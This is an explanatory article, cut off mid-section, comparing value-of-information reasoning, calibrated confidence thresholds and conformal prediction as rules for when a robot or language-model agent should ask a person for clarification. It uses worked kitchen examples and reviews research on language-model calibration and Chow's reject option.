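# When a machine should ask for help: conformal prediction and uncertainty thresholds compared with value of information

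## What choice does a machine face when it could ask for help?

Robots and software agents increasingly take instructions in everyday language, which are often incomplete. A machine that receives an incomplete instruction can act on its best guess at what the person meant or ask. The guess may be wrong, but asking interrupts someone and delays the task. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and decision theory have proposed many rules for choosing between the two. Some compare the expected benefit of an answer with the drawbacks of asking. Others make the machine ask whenever a measure of its uncertainty crosses a fixed threshold.

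*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that suits both kinds of rule. A person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave". Two bowls are on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The person means the plastic bowl but has not said so, and the metal bowl could damage the microwave or start a fire. In the paper's system, KnowNo, a language model proposes possible next steps, and the robot asks the person for help when it cannot narrow them down to one.

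### The parts of the choice

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) state the problem in a general form in *Value of Information*. The user has an intention, θ, which the agent cannot observe. The agent assigns a probability to each possible intention and has a list of possible actions. A utility function U(θ, a) measures how well action a serves intention θ. At every turn the agent either asks a question or commits to an action, and its final score is the utility of the action minus a penalty for the questions it asked. Losses, which are utilities with the sign reversed, work equally well.

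The loss (L) is how bad a wrong action is. The ask cost (c) is how much a question burdens the person and the task, measured in the same units. For the bowl, suppose L is 100 and c is 2. If the person answers truthfully, a small table of losses describes the whole problem.

| What the robot does | Person meant plastic | Person meant metal |
|---|---|---|
| Places the plastic bowl | 0 | 100 |
| Places the metal bowl | 100 | 0 |
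| Asks, then places the bowl the person names | 2 | 2 |

The units are arbitrary. Only the ratio matters, and here one wrong bowl is as bad as fifty questions. A realistic table would give the two mistakes different values, since heating the metal bowl can start a fire, while heating the plastic one probably wastes a few minutes. Using 100 for both keeps the arithmetic simple.

The ask cost is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Dong and colleagues define it as the user's time and effort and assign the same value to every question, though they acknowledge that modeling mental effort well is still an open research problem. A question takes little effort for someone standing at the counter to answer, but it can delay dinner if that person has left the house. Dong and colleagues also warn that some questions draw out private information, such as medical symptoms.

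The stakes can vary while the penalty for asking stays the same. In one comparison, a correct guess at an animal is worth 1, a correct medical diagnosis is worth 10, and each question subtracts 0.05. It would take 20 questions to cancel out the value of the animal guess and 200 to cancel out the value of the diagnosis.

The agent's confidence (p) is the probability it gives to its most likely option. A robot that gives 90% to the plastic bowl has a confidence of 0.9, and if that probability is accurate, the average loss from acting on it is 10. Confidence also depends on which options the robot has considered. The person may have meant a third bowl, still in the dishwasher. KnowNo allows for this by adding "an option not listed here" to every list of candidate steps.

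The last part is the quality of the answer. Ren and colleagues list their assumption that the person helps faithfully as a limitation of their work. Suppose the person names the wrong bowl one time in twenty and the robot obeys. Wrong answers then add an average loss of 5 to the loss of 2 from asking itself. A vague answer ("the usual one") can be worth even less, because it may leave the robot as unsure as before.

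### Confidence and calibration

A robot's confidence is useful only if it indicates how often the robot is right. Statisticians call probabilities calibrated when they match frequencies in the long run. For example, if a calibrated robot gives 80% to its preferred bowl on each of ten instructions, it should have the right bowl in about eight of them. Luck could easily make that seven or nine, which is why the definition refers to the long run.

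Suppose the robot instead reports 99% confidence on the same ten instructions but is still right on only eight. It calculates an expected loss of 1 from acting, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking, so it acts every time. Choosing the wrong bowl twice results in a total loss of 200, compared with 20 if it had asked all ten times.

Researchers commonly measure this kind of error by sorting answers into bins by confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error:

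ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. A score of zero means confidence and accuracy match in every bin.

To be useful for deciding when to ask, a robot's confidence has to be calibrated and also higher on the cases it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model which always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. A robot with that constant confidence could not use it to tell a clear instruction from an ambiguous one. If bringing the wrong bowl counts as a loss of 100 and asking a question as a loss of 2, the robot would ask about every instruction, even those it had understood.

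### Why a language model's confidence may not be calibrated

Two common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model are to read the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer (the word fragments in which it processes text) and to ask it to state a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that the two are not interchangeable, and that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

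Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is given the text before it, not how likely the answer is to be right. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of its token probabilities, so it varies with length, and Ren and colleagues found it a poor score for comparing plans. They had the model choose among lettered options instead, which reduces the comparison to a single token. This removed the length problem, but when they tried GPT-3.5, it favoured options D and E over A and B.

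The wording of the prompt also affects how confident a model appears. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, using five small open models and four sets of questions. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The scores were on average too low in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and question set under the bare question, and too high in all 20 under the original prompt. A robot that asks for help whenever its confidence is below 50% could therefore produce the same answer and either act on it or ask for help, depending on how its designers phrased the prompt.

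Stated confidence has a different weakness. When a model reports that it is 90% sure, the report is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper, traces the problem to models learning how people express confidence, which doesn't show how often those people are right.

 

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap in a preregistered test of eleven models. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. In the bowl example, a robot with that gap expects to lose 12 by acting but loses 21 on average. If asking a question loses it 2, the error does no harm, because the robot asks either way. If asking lost it 15, the robot would act when it should ask.

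The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern the average doesn't show. When asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34.2% chance of success, but the true chance was 9.6%. Models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this kind of question than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.037 against 0.150. The models dated from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may have improved, but their developers publish little evidence either way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

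Training explains part of the problem. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training on text, but the later training that makes them helpful assistants worsens calibration even as accuracy rises. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to a small set of components inside two models and improved calibration by intervening on them, so the problem may be partly fixable.

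Most of this evidence comes from questions of fact, whereas the robot's doubt is about what a person meant. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of doubt by removing a key detail from quiz questions that had a single right answer, so that nobody could answer them without asking what they referred to. The models almost never asked. They picked one reading and answered it with apparent confidence, and the usual uncertainty scores were lower on these questions than on ordinary questions the models had got wrong. For some models, stated confidence indicated the ambiguity better than the other scores did. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the bowl example and has the least reassuring result, though it left out reasoning models and covered only quiz questions.

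Goloburda and colleagues also found the opposite error. When several answers are equally good, a model spreads its probability over them, so each one looks doubtful. If the counter held two plastic bowls and the person would be happy with either, the robot might give 50% to each, and its confidence would be low even though asking would be pointless.

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into motor commands without a written plan, can also be miscalibrated (Zollo and Zemel, 2025, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*). For example, a robot can miss its grasp and go on issuing confident commands. *CalVLA* (2026) suggests that this miscalibration arises because the models learn by imitating demonstrations, which does not explicitly teach them whether an attempt will succeed.

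### A price or a guarantee

A second kind of rule estimates how much an answer would improve the robot's decision, which decision theorists call the value of information. The robot asks if that value is greater than the penalty for asking. When the robot is 90% sure of the plastic bowl, its expected loss is 10 if it acts without asking and 0 if it gets a truthful answer first, so asking is worth a penalty of 2.

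The other family of methods uses a cutoff to decide when to ask. The simplest is a threshold rule, in which the robot asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed number. KnowNo uses conformal prediction. The user chooses an error level (ε), the share of misses they will tolerate, and past cases with known answers determine which options the robot may rule out. The robot acts only if exactly one option is left.

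The conformal guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poorly calibrated, as long as the past cases are a fair sample of the next one. This is an advantage over a value-of-information rule, which treats the agent's probabilities as accurate. The robot that reported 99% and was right on eight instructions in ten would follow such a rule and keep choosing wrong bowls. A designer who has a few hundred labelled cases and distrusts the model's percentages has good reason to prefer the guarantee.

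But the guarantee stays the same however large the loss from a mistake or from asking. Ren and colleagues set ε at 15% in several of their experiments, which allows about fifteen misses in a hundred instructions. If each miss were a wrong bowl with a loss of 100, the total loss would be 1,500, compared with 200 for asking every time. If the loss from a wrong bowl were only 5, the same fifteen misses would total 75, and asking every time would waste the person's patience.

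*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty for people who use these methods as advice. Calibrated probabilities let each person weigh the possible errors by how bad each would be for them. A list of options that probably contains the right one does not show which option is likelier, so the person still needs a way to choose among them. Yet conformal prediction became popular largely because calibrated probabilities are hard to get from modern models. This leaves the question of what a designer gains and loses by relying on a guarantee about the list instead of weighing the consequences of each error.

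## When does value of information say to ask?

A robot that weighs the consequences of each error has to estimate the value of an answer before hearing it. Decision theorists developed a way to do this in the 1960s, while studying how much to spend on gathering evidence. Raiffa and Schlaifer, in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), measured the value of information by how much it raises expected utility. In "Information Value Theory" (1966), Ronald Howard imagined a construction company about to submit a sealed bid, and asked what it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid in advance. The amount depends on how the company would use the knowledge, and is zero if it would submit the same bid whatever it learned.

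### The rule, step by step

Dong and colleagues apply this calculation to a machine's questions. The agent's belief, b, is its set of probabilities b(θ) for the user's possible intentions. The expected utility of an action is its utility under each intention, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(a | b) = Σ_θ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

If the agent acts now, it should choose the action with the highest expected utility. The value of acting now is therefore:

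V(b) = max_a EU(a | b)

For the robot that is 90% sure of the plastic bowl, placing that bowl has an expected utility of −10 and placing the metal one has −90, so V(b) is −10.

The best action does not always match the most likely intention. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who thinks a patient probably has psoriasis but might have melanoma. The doctor may do better to follow up as if it were melanoma, because a delay would be so harmful. Similarly, suppose a robot is 60% sure the person meant the metal bowl rather than the plastic one, and that wrongly placing the metal bowl loses 100 while wrongly placing the plastic one loses 5. The robot should place the plastic bowl, because the expected loss is 3 (60% of 5), compared with 40 (40% of 100) for placing the metal one.

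The next step is to value the decision the agent would make after hearing an answer. If the agent asks question q and hears answer y, its belief changes to b_y, and the best it can then expect is V(b_y). It does not know beforehand which answer it will get, so it averages over all of them:

V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) × V(b_y)

The value of information is the improvement over acting now:

VoI(q) = V_post(b, q) − V(b)

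The agent asks question q when VoI(q) is greater than the ask cost, c. If several questions qualify, it asks the one with the largest VoI(q) − c. If none qualifies, it acts.

With a truthful answer about the bowls, V_post is 0, so the question is worth 0 − (−10) = 10. The ask cost is 2, so the robot gains 8 on average by asking.

Howard described perfect information as the help of a clairvoyant. Its value is useful to calculate first, because no real answer can be worth more. If the person has left the house and the penalty for asking is 12, more than perfect information is worth, the robot can skip the question without working out how the person might reply.

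### When the person may be wrong

People misspeak and mishear. Suppose the person names the bowl they meant only 90% of the time, whichever bowl that is. The robot could then hear "plastic" for two reasons. Either the person meant plastic and said so, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or they meant metal and misspoke, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total probability of hearing "plastic" is 0.82, so after hearing it the robot should be about 98.8% sure (0.81 / 0.82) that the person meant the plastic bowl. The same method gives the figures for "metal".

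| The person says | Chance of this answer | Probability of plastic afterwards | Expected loss from the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Plastic" | 0.82 | 0.988 | 1.2 |
| "Metal" | 0.18 | 0.5 | 50 |

If the answer is "plastic", the robot would place the plastic bowl, as it would have without asking. If the answer is "metal", the two bowls are equally likely to be the right one, so it has no reason to switch. The expected loss averaged over the two answers is therefore still 10. The question has no value, and with an ask cost of 2, the robot should act without asking.

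The answer would still reduce the robot's uncertainty, measured as entropy, from 0.47 bits to 0.26 on average. An agent that chose what to ask by information gain would consider this a good question. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, object to information gain because a question can score highly on it without helping with the task.

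Suppose there are two options with equal losses, and let r be the share of the person's answers that are right. If r is higher than the robot's confidence p, the robot should do whatever the person says, and the answer is worth (r − p) × L. Otherwise it is worth nothing. A person who is right 95% of the time gives a robot with 90% confidence an answer worth 5, which justifies the ask cost. An answer from a person who is right 90% of the time is worth nothing to that robot, but would be worth 30 to a robot with 60% confidence.

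Information can be valuable even when it is uncertain. A lecture in the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, gives the example of an economist who forecasts the market. When the economist predicts a rise, the market rises about 82% of the time. The economist predicts a rise with probability 0.485, which leads to a choice worth 1,164 on average, while any other forecast leads to a choice worth 500. The average is 822 with the economist's help and 580 without it, so the forecast is worth 242. The forecasts have value because different ones lead to different choices.

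### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The noisy answer about the bowls had zero value, and its value could not have been negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and its history. Good was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor could estimate a horse's chances from the jockey alone or from many more facts about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence.

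Good's answer was that the better-informed bet has an expected utility at least as high as the less-informed bet's. Before him, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a two-page note that went undiscovered until 1986, Janina Hosiasson had published a version for repeated bets in 1931, and Leonard Savage had given his own proof in 1954.

The reasoning behind the proof is that an agent can always hear an answer and then do what it would have done without it. An agent that acts now must choose one action to cover every answer it might have heard. An agent that asks first can choose a different action for each. The philosopher Brian Skyrms makes the comparison easier to see by writing the value of choosing now as a sum over the results that an experiment could have had. Let f(a, y) be the part of action a's expected utility that comes from cases where the answer would be y:

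f(a, y) = Σ_θ b(θ) × p(y | θ) × U(θ, a)

Choosing after the answer then gives the left side of this inequality, and choosing before it gives the right side:

Σ_y max_a f(a, y) ≥ max_a Σ_y f(a, y)

The two sides are equal when a single action is among the best after every possible answer. That was the case with the person who was right 90% of the time.

A graph with the probability that the person meant plastic on the horizontal axis and expected utility on the vertical axis shows the same result. Placing the plastic bowl gives a straight line that rises from −100 to 0, and placing the metal one gives a straight line that falls from 0 to −100. The robot always chooses the action with the higher expected utility, so V(b) is V-shaped, with a minimum of −50 at even odds. This curve is convex, which means that a straight line joining any two points on it never passes below the curve.

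An answer moves the robot's belief left or right on this graph, and under Bayes' rule the possible new beliefs average out to the old one. The person who is right 90% of the time moves the belief from 0.9 to 0.988 or 0.5. Both points lie on the same arm of the V, so the average height stays at −10. A person who is right 95% of the time moves it to 0.994 or 0.32. The second point is on the other arm, where the robot would switch bowls, so the average height rises to −5.

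Good's theorem makes assumptions that a real robot may not meet. The answer has to be free in every sense, with no time or opportunities lost in getting it. Asking must not change what the person wants, as it might if the question made them reconsider. The agent must also assign a single probability to each intention, update those probabilities by Bayes' rule, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Agents that follow other decision rules, such as judging each action by its worst case, sometimes decline free information.

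Graves (1989) observed that Good argued as if the agent already had the evidence, and extended the argument to evidence that arrives later. An agent deciding whether to ask doesn't have the answer yet, so it has to predict how its beliefs will change. Dong and colleagues' agent does this by imagining an answer and having a language model estimate the probabilities again, but those estimates need not obey Bayes' rule. If the model reported 99% confidence in the plastic bowl after any reply, even to a question about the weather, the expected loss would seem to fall from 10 to 1, and the agent would value the weather question at 9.

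Even when an agent meets every condition, the guarantee covers only the results it expects given its own beliefs. Suppose asking carries no penalty, and the robot thinks the person is right 95% of the time when the true figure is 80%. The robot asks, does whatever the person says, and loses 20 on average, twice what it would have lost by placing the plastic bowl without asking.

### Looking only one question ahead

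Dong and colleagues' agent values each question as if it had to act immediately after the answer. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can lead the agent to stop asking too early.

Suppose two housemates have each chosen soup or salad. Each is equally likely to have chosen either, and their choices are independent. The robot should bring out one large serving bowl if they chose the same dish and two small ones if they chose different dishes. Bringing the wrong bowls loses 100. Before asking anything, the robot has a 50% chance of being right, so its expected loss is 50.

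Asking either housemate alone does not help the robot. If one says soup, the other is still as likely to want salad as soup, so the robot's odds are still even. But if it asks both, it knows which bowls to bring.

| Plan | Expected loss from wrong bowls | Ask costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask one housemate | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| Ask both | 0 | 4 | 4 |

An agent that looks one question ahead finds that neither question alone would reduce its expected loss, and that asking either would add 2 to it. It therefore acts without asking, with an expected loss of 50, although asking both questions would eliminate that loss and add only 4.

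This error can only make an agent act when it should ask. If asking one question and then acting is better than acting now, being able to ask more questions afterwards cannot make asking worse. So when an agent that looks one step ahead decides to ask, it is right to ask as long as its inputs are accurate, though it may pick the wrong question. When it decides to act, it may have missed a pair of questions like the one above.

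Planning further ahead quickly requires much more computation. An agent with five possible questions, each with three possible answers, has 15 cases to evaluate if it looks one question ahead and 3,375 if it looks three ahead. Each case may need several calls to a language model. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues describe exact planning as intractable, and their agent also assumes that it will act immediately after an answer. A better list of questions can sometimes solve the problem with less computation. "Do you both want the same dish?" is worth 50 by itself, so even an agent that looks one question ahead would ask it.

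### What the robot needs to know

To apply the rule, the agent needs beliefs about what the person meant, a utility for each combination of intention and action, a model of how the person would answer, and an ask cost. These can be approximate, because the agent only needs to know whether the answer is worth more than the ask cost. The table below shows how far each figure in the bowl example with a truthful person could change, with the others held fixed, before asking stopped being worthwhile.

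| Input | Value in the example | Asking stops being worthwhile at |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the person meant metal | 10% | 2% |
| Loss from a wrong bowl | 100 | 20 |
| Ask cost | 2 | 10 |
| Share of answers that are right | 100% | 92% |

The robot would still be right to ask even if a designer had overestimated the loss by nearly a factor of five, or underestimated the ask cost by as much. The decision is much more sensitive to the quality of the answers. If the person names the wrong bowl more than 8% of the time, asking no longer makes sense, yet KnowNo assumes faithful help.

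Dong and colleagues restrict the agent to yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so each question has a short list of possible replies. A language model estimates how likely each reply would be under each intention. The restriction makes it possible to sum over the replies, but it excludes open questions, which might sometimes be the natural ones to ask.

The utility of an action also depends on what the person can do afterwards. The example so far has assumed that the robot can't be corrected once it places a bowl. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for a user who corrects the agent after it acts, and they count the information in that correction as part of the value of acting. Suppose someone standing by the microwave can stop the robot before it presses start, with a loss of 4. Acting at once then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than the loss of 2 from asking, so the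 robot should reach for the plastic bowl and let the person object. If nobody is there to stop it, it should still ask first.

Finally, the rule subtracts the ask cost from the value of the answer, which makes sense only if the two are in the same units and add up. Raiffa and Schlaifer introduced the value of information for problems where both conditions hold. The two would not add up if a question annoyed someone more when the robot then got the bowl wrong anyway.

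Valuing questions in money raises a related difficulty. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares the rise in expected utility from a piece of information with the most that someone should pay for it. The two measures always rank pieces of information in the same order for a person who values every extra dollar equally, but they may rank them differently for a person who dislikes risk.

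The paper gives an example of two departments in one organisation. The first can do nothing or take a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing 1,000 dollars. The second can take a guaranteed 1,000 dollars or a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 2,000 and a 10% chance of losing 2,000. Each could learn the outcome of its gamble in advance. Over a range of risk aversion, that knowledge raises expected utility more in the first department, but the second should pay more for it. A designer who states the cost of asking in dollars and the outcomes in utility therefore has to convert one into the other before subtracting.

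## When does a confidence threshold give the same answer?

In the simplest version of the problem, a confidence threshold, such as 85%, works as well as calculating the value of information, provided the designer picks the right number. That number depends on the loss and the ask cost, so the designer still has to do the work of putting both on one scale.

### The equivalence

Assume that every wrong action loses L, a right action loses nothing, the person always answers truthfully, and the robot's confidence p is calibrated. If the robot acts on its most likely option, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks, it loses c and then acts correctly. Asking is better when:

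(1 − p) × L > c

Dividing by L and rearranging gives:

p < 1 − c/L

The left side of the first inequality is the value of a truthful answer. A threshold at 1 − c/L therefore gives the same decision as the value-of-information rule except in ties, where either choice is equally good.

With a penalty of 2 for asking, the threshold is 0.98 if choosing the wrong bowl loses 100 and 0.60 if it loses 5. A designer who sets 0.85 for both will get some decisions wrong. A robot that is 90% sure would act, which is right when the loss is 5 but wrong when it is 100. At 80% confidence the robot would ask, which is unnecessary when the loss is 5. When Dong and colleagues searched for the best threshold in a guessing game, it also depended on the penalty, falling from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty per question rose from 0.01 to 0.10.

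C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 for pattern recognition, where a classifier may "reject" a case instead of labelling it. A machine that sorts mail, for example, could leave a smudged digit to a clerk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how errors fall as rejections rise. Researchers now use the name "Chow's rule" for the policy of rejecting a case when its highest probability is below a threshold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes the usual version for two classes, in which the penalty for a rejection is less than half the penalty for an error. If it were more than half, the classifier would never reject anything, because its confidence in the likelier of two classes is at least 50%.

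### What happens when an assumption fails

If some mistakes are worse than others, confidence alone cannot determine whether to ask. In the earlier case, wrongly placing the metal bowl loses 100 and wrongly placing the plastic one loses 5. A robot that is 70% sure of the plastic bowl should place it, with an expected loss of 1.5. A robot that is 70% sure of the metal bowl has an expected loss of 30 if it places that bowl and 3.5 if it places the plastic one, so it should ask. Both robots are equally confident, so no single threshold gives the right decision for both.

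When some errors are worse than others, the machine should compare the ask cost with the expected loss of the best available action. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) notes that Chow's 1970 paper covered only equally bad errors and that later researchers extended the rule in this way. To use the extended rule, the designer has to know the costs of right decisions, wrong decisions and rejections, as *MOBA* (2019) points out.

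A loss from right actions affects the threshold less. Suppose the robot loses 20 when it places the right bowl, because heating food takes time, and 100 when it places the wrong one. It loses the 20 whether it guesses correctly or asks first, so a wrong guess adds only 80, and the threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.975.

Unreliable answers lower the threshold further. With two options and a person who is right a share r of the time, the threshold is r − c/L, from the earlier formula for the value of an answer. In the bowl example, that is 0.93 for a person who is right 95% of the time. This threshold is fixed only if r is the same for every question. But r can vary, because people usually know which bowl they meant but may not know which one is safe in a microwave.

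The proof also assumes that one answer removes all uncertainty. Suppose a robot is 60% sure the person wants the blue mug, and bringing the wrong one has a loss of 100. In one kitchen, the remaining 40% is all on the red mug, and in another it is split equally among the red mug and three others. Asking "Do you mean the red mug?" reduces the expected loss by 40 in the first kitchen, because either answer identifies the mug. The reduction is only 10 in the second, because the answer is probably no, which leaves four possible mugs. If the ask cost were 20, the robot should ask this question only in the first kitchen, although its confidence is the same in both.

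Calibration is the assumption that language models are most likely to violate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, a robot might be right only 80% of the time when it reports 99% confidence in the metal bowl, but be well calibrated for the plastic one. Its designer could keep the 0.98 threshold for the plastic bowl and make the robot always ask before it places the metal one.

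Some miscalibration doesn't harm a threshold rule. Suppose a robot reports 99% confidence on cases it gets right 90% of the time, and 95% on cases it gets right 70% of the time. Both figures are too high, but they rank the cases correctly, so a threshold between 95% and 99% still separates them. Franc and colleagues call an uncertainty score proper if it ranks cases in the same order as their true expected losses. Any proper score is enough for an optimal rule, as long as the designer uses labelled cases to set the threshold.

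A score that ranks cases in the wrong order is much harder to fix, because moving the threshold doesn't change the order. Goloburda and colleagues found this kind of error when they removed key details from quiz questions. An agent with a threshold low enough to flag the incomplete questions would also ask about many complete ones, where the person has nothing to add.

One response is to learn the ranking directly from a classifier's mistakes. In *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, Franc and Prusa (2019) trained a score this way on ten classification problems. It outperformed the probabilities from logistic regression and a common score based on distance from the classifier's decision boundary. The method needs examples with known answers, and the experiments used conventional classifiers, so the results don't show how well a robot could rank its uncertainty about what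 people mean.

Finally, the right option may be missing from the list. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx et al., 2024) distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons to reject a case. A confidence threshold can miss novelty, such as the third bowl in the dishwasher, because confidence compares only the options on the robot's list.

### The price inside an error target

Many designers would rather set a tolerable error rate than assign a loss to each mistake, but the rate they choose still implies one. For example, a robot might face 100 tasks, with calibrated confidence of 0.99 on 50 of them, 0.9 on 30 and 0.6 on 20. If it never asks for help, it will take an average of 0.5 wrong actions in the first group, 3 in the second and 8 in the third, or 11.5 in total. The next table shows the results as the robot asks more often, with a loss of 2 each time it asks and two possible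 losses for a mistake.

| When the robot asks | Help rate (share of tasks in which it asks) | Wrong actions per 100 tasks | Total loss if L = 10 | Total loss if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 11.5 | 115 | 1,150 |
| At confidence 0.6 | 20% | 3.5 | 75 | 390 |
| At confidence 0.6 or 0.9 | 50% | 0.5 | 105 | 150 |
| Always | 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A designer who wants at most 3.5 wrong actions per 100 tasks, with as few questions as possible, would choose the second row. Someone who weighed mistakes against questions would choose it only if L/c were between 2.5 and 10. Below 2.5, asking would not be worthwhile even on the tasks at 0.6, and above 10 it would be worthwhile on the tasks at 0.9 too. The 3.5% target therefore implies that a mistake is as bad as 2.5 to 10 questions. In the original bowl example a mistake is as bad as 50 questions, and the same target leads to a total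 loss of 390 when 150 was possible.

The general argument uses a Lagrange multiplier, which replaces a limit with a penalty. Let A be the help rate and E the share of all tasks that end in a wrong action. The designer wants the smallest A that keeps E within the target. Instead of imposing the limit directly, choose a positive number μ and minimise:

A + μ × E

Before dividing by the number of tasks, each task adds 1 to this sum if the robot asks and an average of μ × (1 − p) if it acts. The robot should therefore ask when μ × (1 − p) is greater than 1, that is, when p < 1 − 1/μ. This is the threshold from the equivalence, with μ in place of L/c. No other rule can achieve the same error rate with fewer questions, because that would bring A + μ × E below its minimum. The designer adjusts μ until E meets the target, and the final μ is the number of questions that count as much as one mistake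 under that target.

Some targets fall between two rows of the table. To reach 3 wrong actions per 100 tasks, the robot could ask on all the tasks with confidence 0.6 and on a random one in six of those with confidence 0.9, for a help rate of 25%. There, μ is exactly 10, because avoiding each further mistake takes ten more questions.

Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the error rate can be calculated from rejection rates alone, which here means how often the robot asks for help. Suppose the designer gradually raises the highest chance of error at which the robot will still act, and the help rate drops by 50 percentage points at 1%, by 30 at 10% and by 20 at 40%. Multiplying each drop by the chance of error at which it happens gives 0.5 + 3 + 8 = 11.5 wrong actions per 100 tasks. A designer could estimate the error rate this way without knowing the right answers, but only if the robot's confidence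 is calibrated.

### Why a 5% target does not mean asking at 5% doubt

The target so far has applied to mistakes as a share of all tasks. Researchers who study reject-option classifiers usually measure mistakes as a share of the cases the machine decides itself. For a robot, this is the unaided error rate. In the second row of the table, the robot makes 3.5 mistakes in the 80 tasks it handles alone, so this rate is 4.4%.

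Franc and Prusa proved that rules with a limit on this rate and rules with an explicit rejection cost belong to the same family. Both accept cases whose expected loss is below a cutoff and reject those above it. For a target λ, they write the cutoff as:

γ = λ + b

Here b is zero or more and depends on how many easy and hard cases there are. If every mistake counts as 1, γ corresponds to the rejection cost, which is c/L in the bowl example.

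A designer who chose a 5% target to be cautious might be surprised by how far the cutoff is from 5% and how little weight it gives to mistakes. The 50 tasks at 0.99 produce 0.5 expected mistakes when the target allows 2.5, which leaves 2 to spare. The 30 tasks at 0.9 produce 3 when the target allows 1.5, which uses up 1.5 of those 2. With the remaining 0.5, the robot can act on one or two of the 20 tasks at 0.6. The cutoff is therefore a 40% chance of error on a single task, which implies that a mistake is only 2.5 times as bad as a question.

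The implied weight of a mistake, measured in questions, also changes with the workload. Suppose instructions become vaguer, and the robot's confidence is 0.99 on only 20 tasks, 0.9 on 50 and 0.6 on 30. The easy tasks leave only 0.8 of a mistake to spare, which is enough to act on 16 of the 50 tasks at 0.9. The cutoff falls from 40% to 10%, and the implied weight of a mistake rises from 2.5 questions to 10, though neither mistakes nor questions have become worse. A designer who fixed the weight would keep the cutoff where it was and accept a different error rate.

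There are good reasons to set a target anyway. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of an error and the cost of a rejection may be in different physical units, and Franc and Prusa give medical diagnosis as an example where the cost of rejection is hard to state. An organisation may also have a fixed capacity to answer questions. If one person supervising a fleet of robots can handle 20 questions per 100 tasks, that limit is easier to state than the cost of each interruption. Franc and colleagues proved that the best rule under such a cap also uses a cutoff on expected loss. The second row of the table shows this rule for the original workload.

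These proofs assume that the designer knows the true probabilities. In practice, the designer has to set the cutoff from data, and Franc and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that finds one from a finite sample. A prediction set is instead a list of options, built to limit how often the right one is missing.

### Entropy and information gain

Some agents use entropy instead of confidence to measure doubt. Entropy depends on the probabilities of all the options, not just the most likely one:

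H(b) = −Σ_θ b(θ) × log₂ b(θ)

With exactly two options, entropy is zero when the agent is certain and one bit when the options are equally likely. Entropy always falls as confidence rises, so every entropy threshold is equivalent to a confidence threshold. A confidence of 0.98, for example, corresponds to about 0.14 bits.

With more than two options, confidence and entropy can rank cases differently. An agent that divides its belief equally between two mugs has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. An agent that gives 70% to one mug and 5% to each of six others has a confidence of 0.7 and an entropy of about 1.66 bits. If bringing the wrong mug loses 100 and asking "which mug?" loses 40, the first agent should ask and the second should act. An entropy threshold of 1.3 bits would reverse these choices. When all mistakes are equally bad, entropy can rank cases in the wrong order, and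 no entropy threshold would correct that.

Information gain applies entropy to a particular question. It is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y | q, b) × H(b_y)

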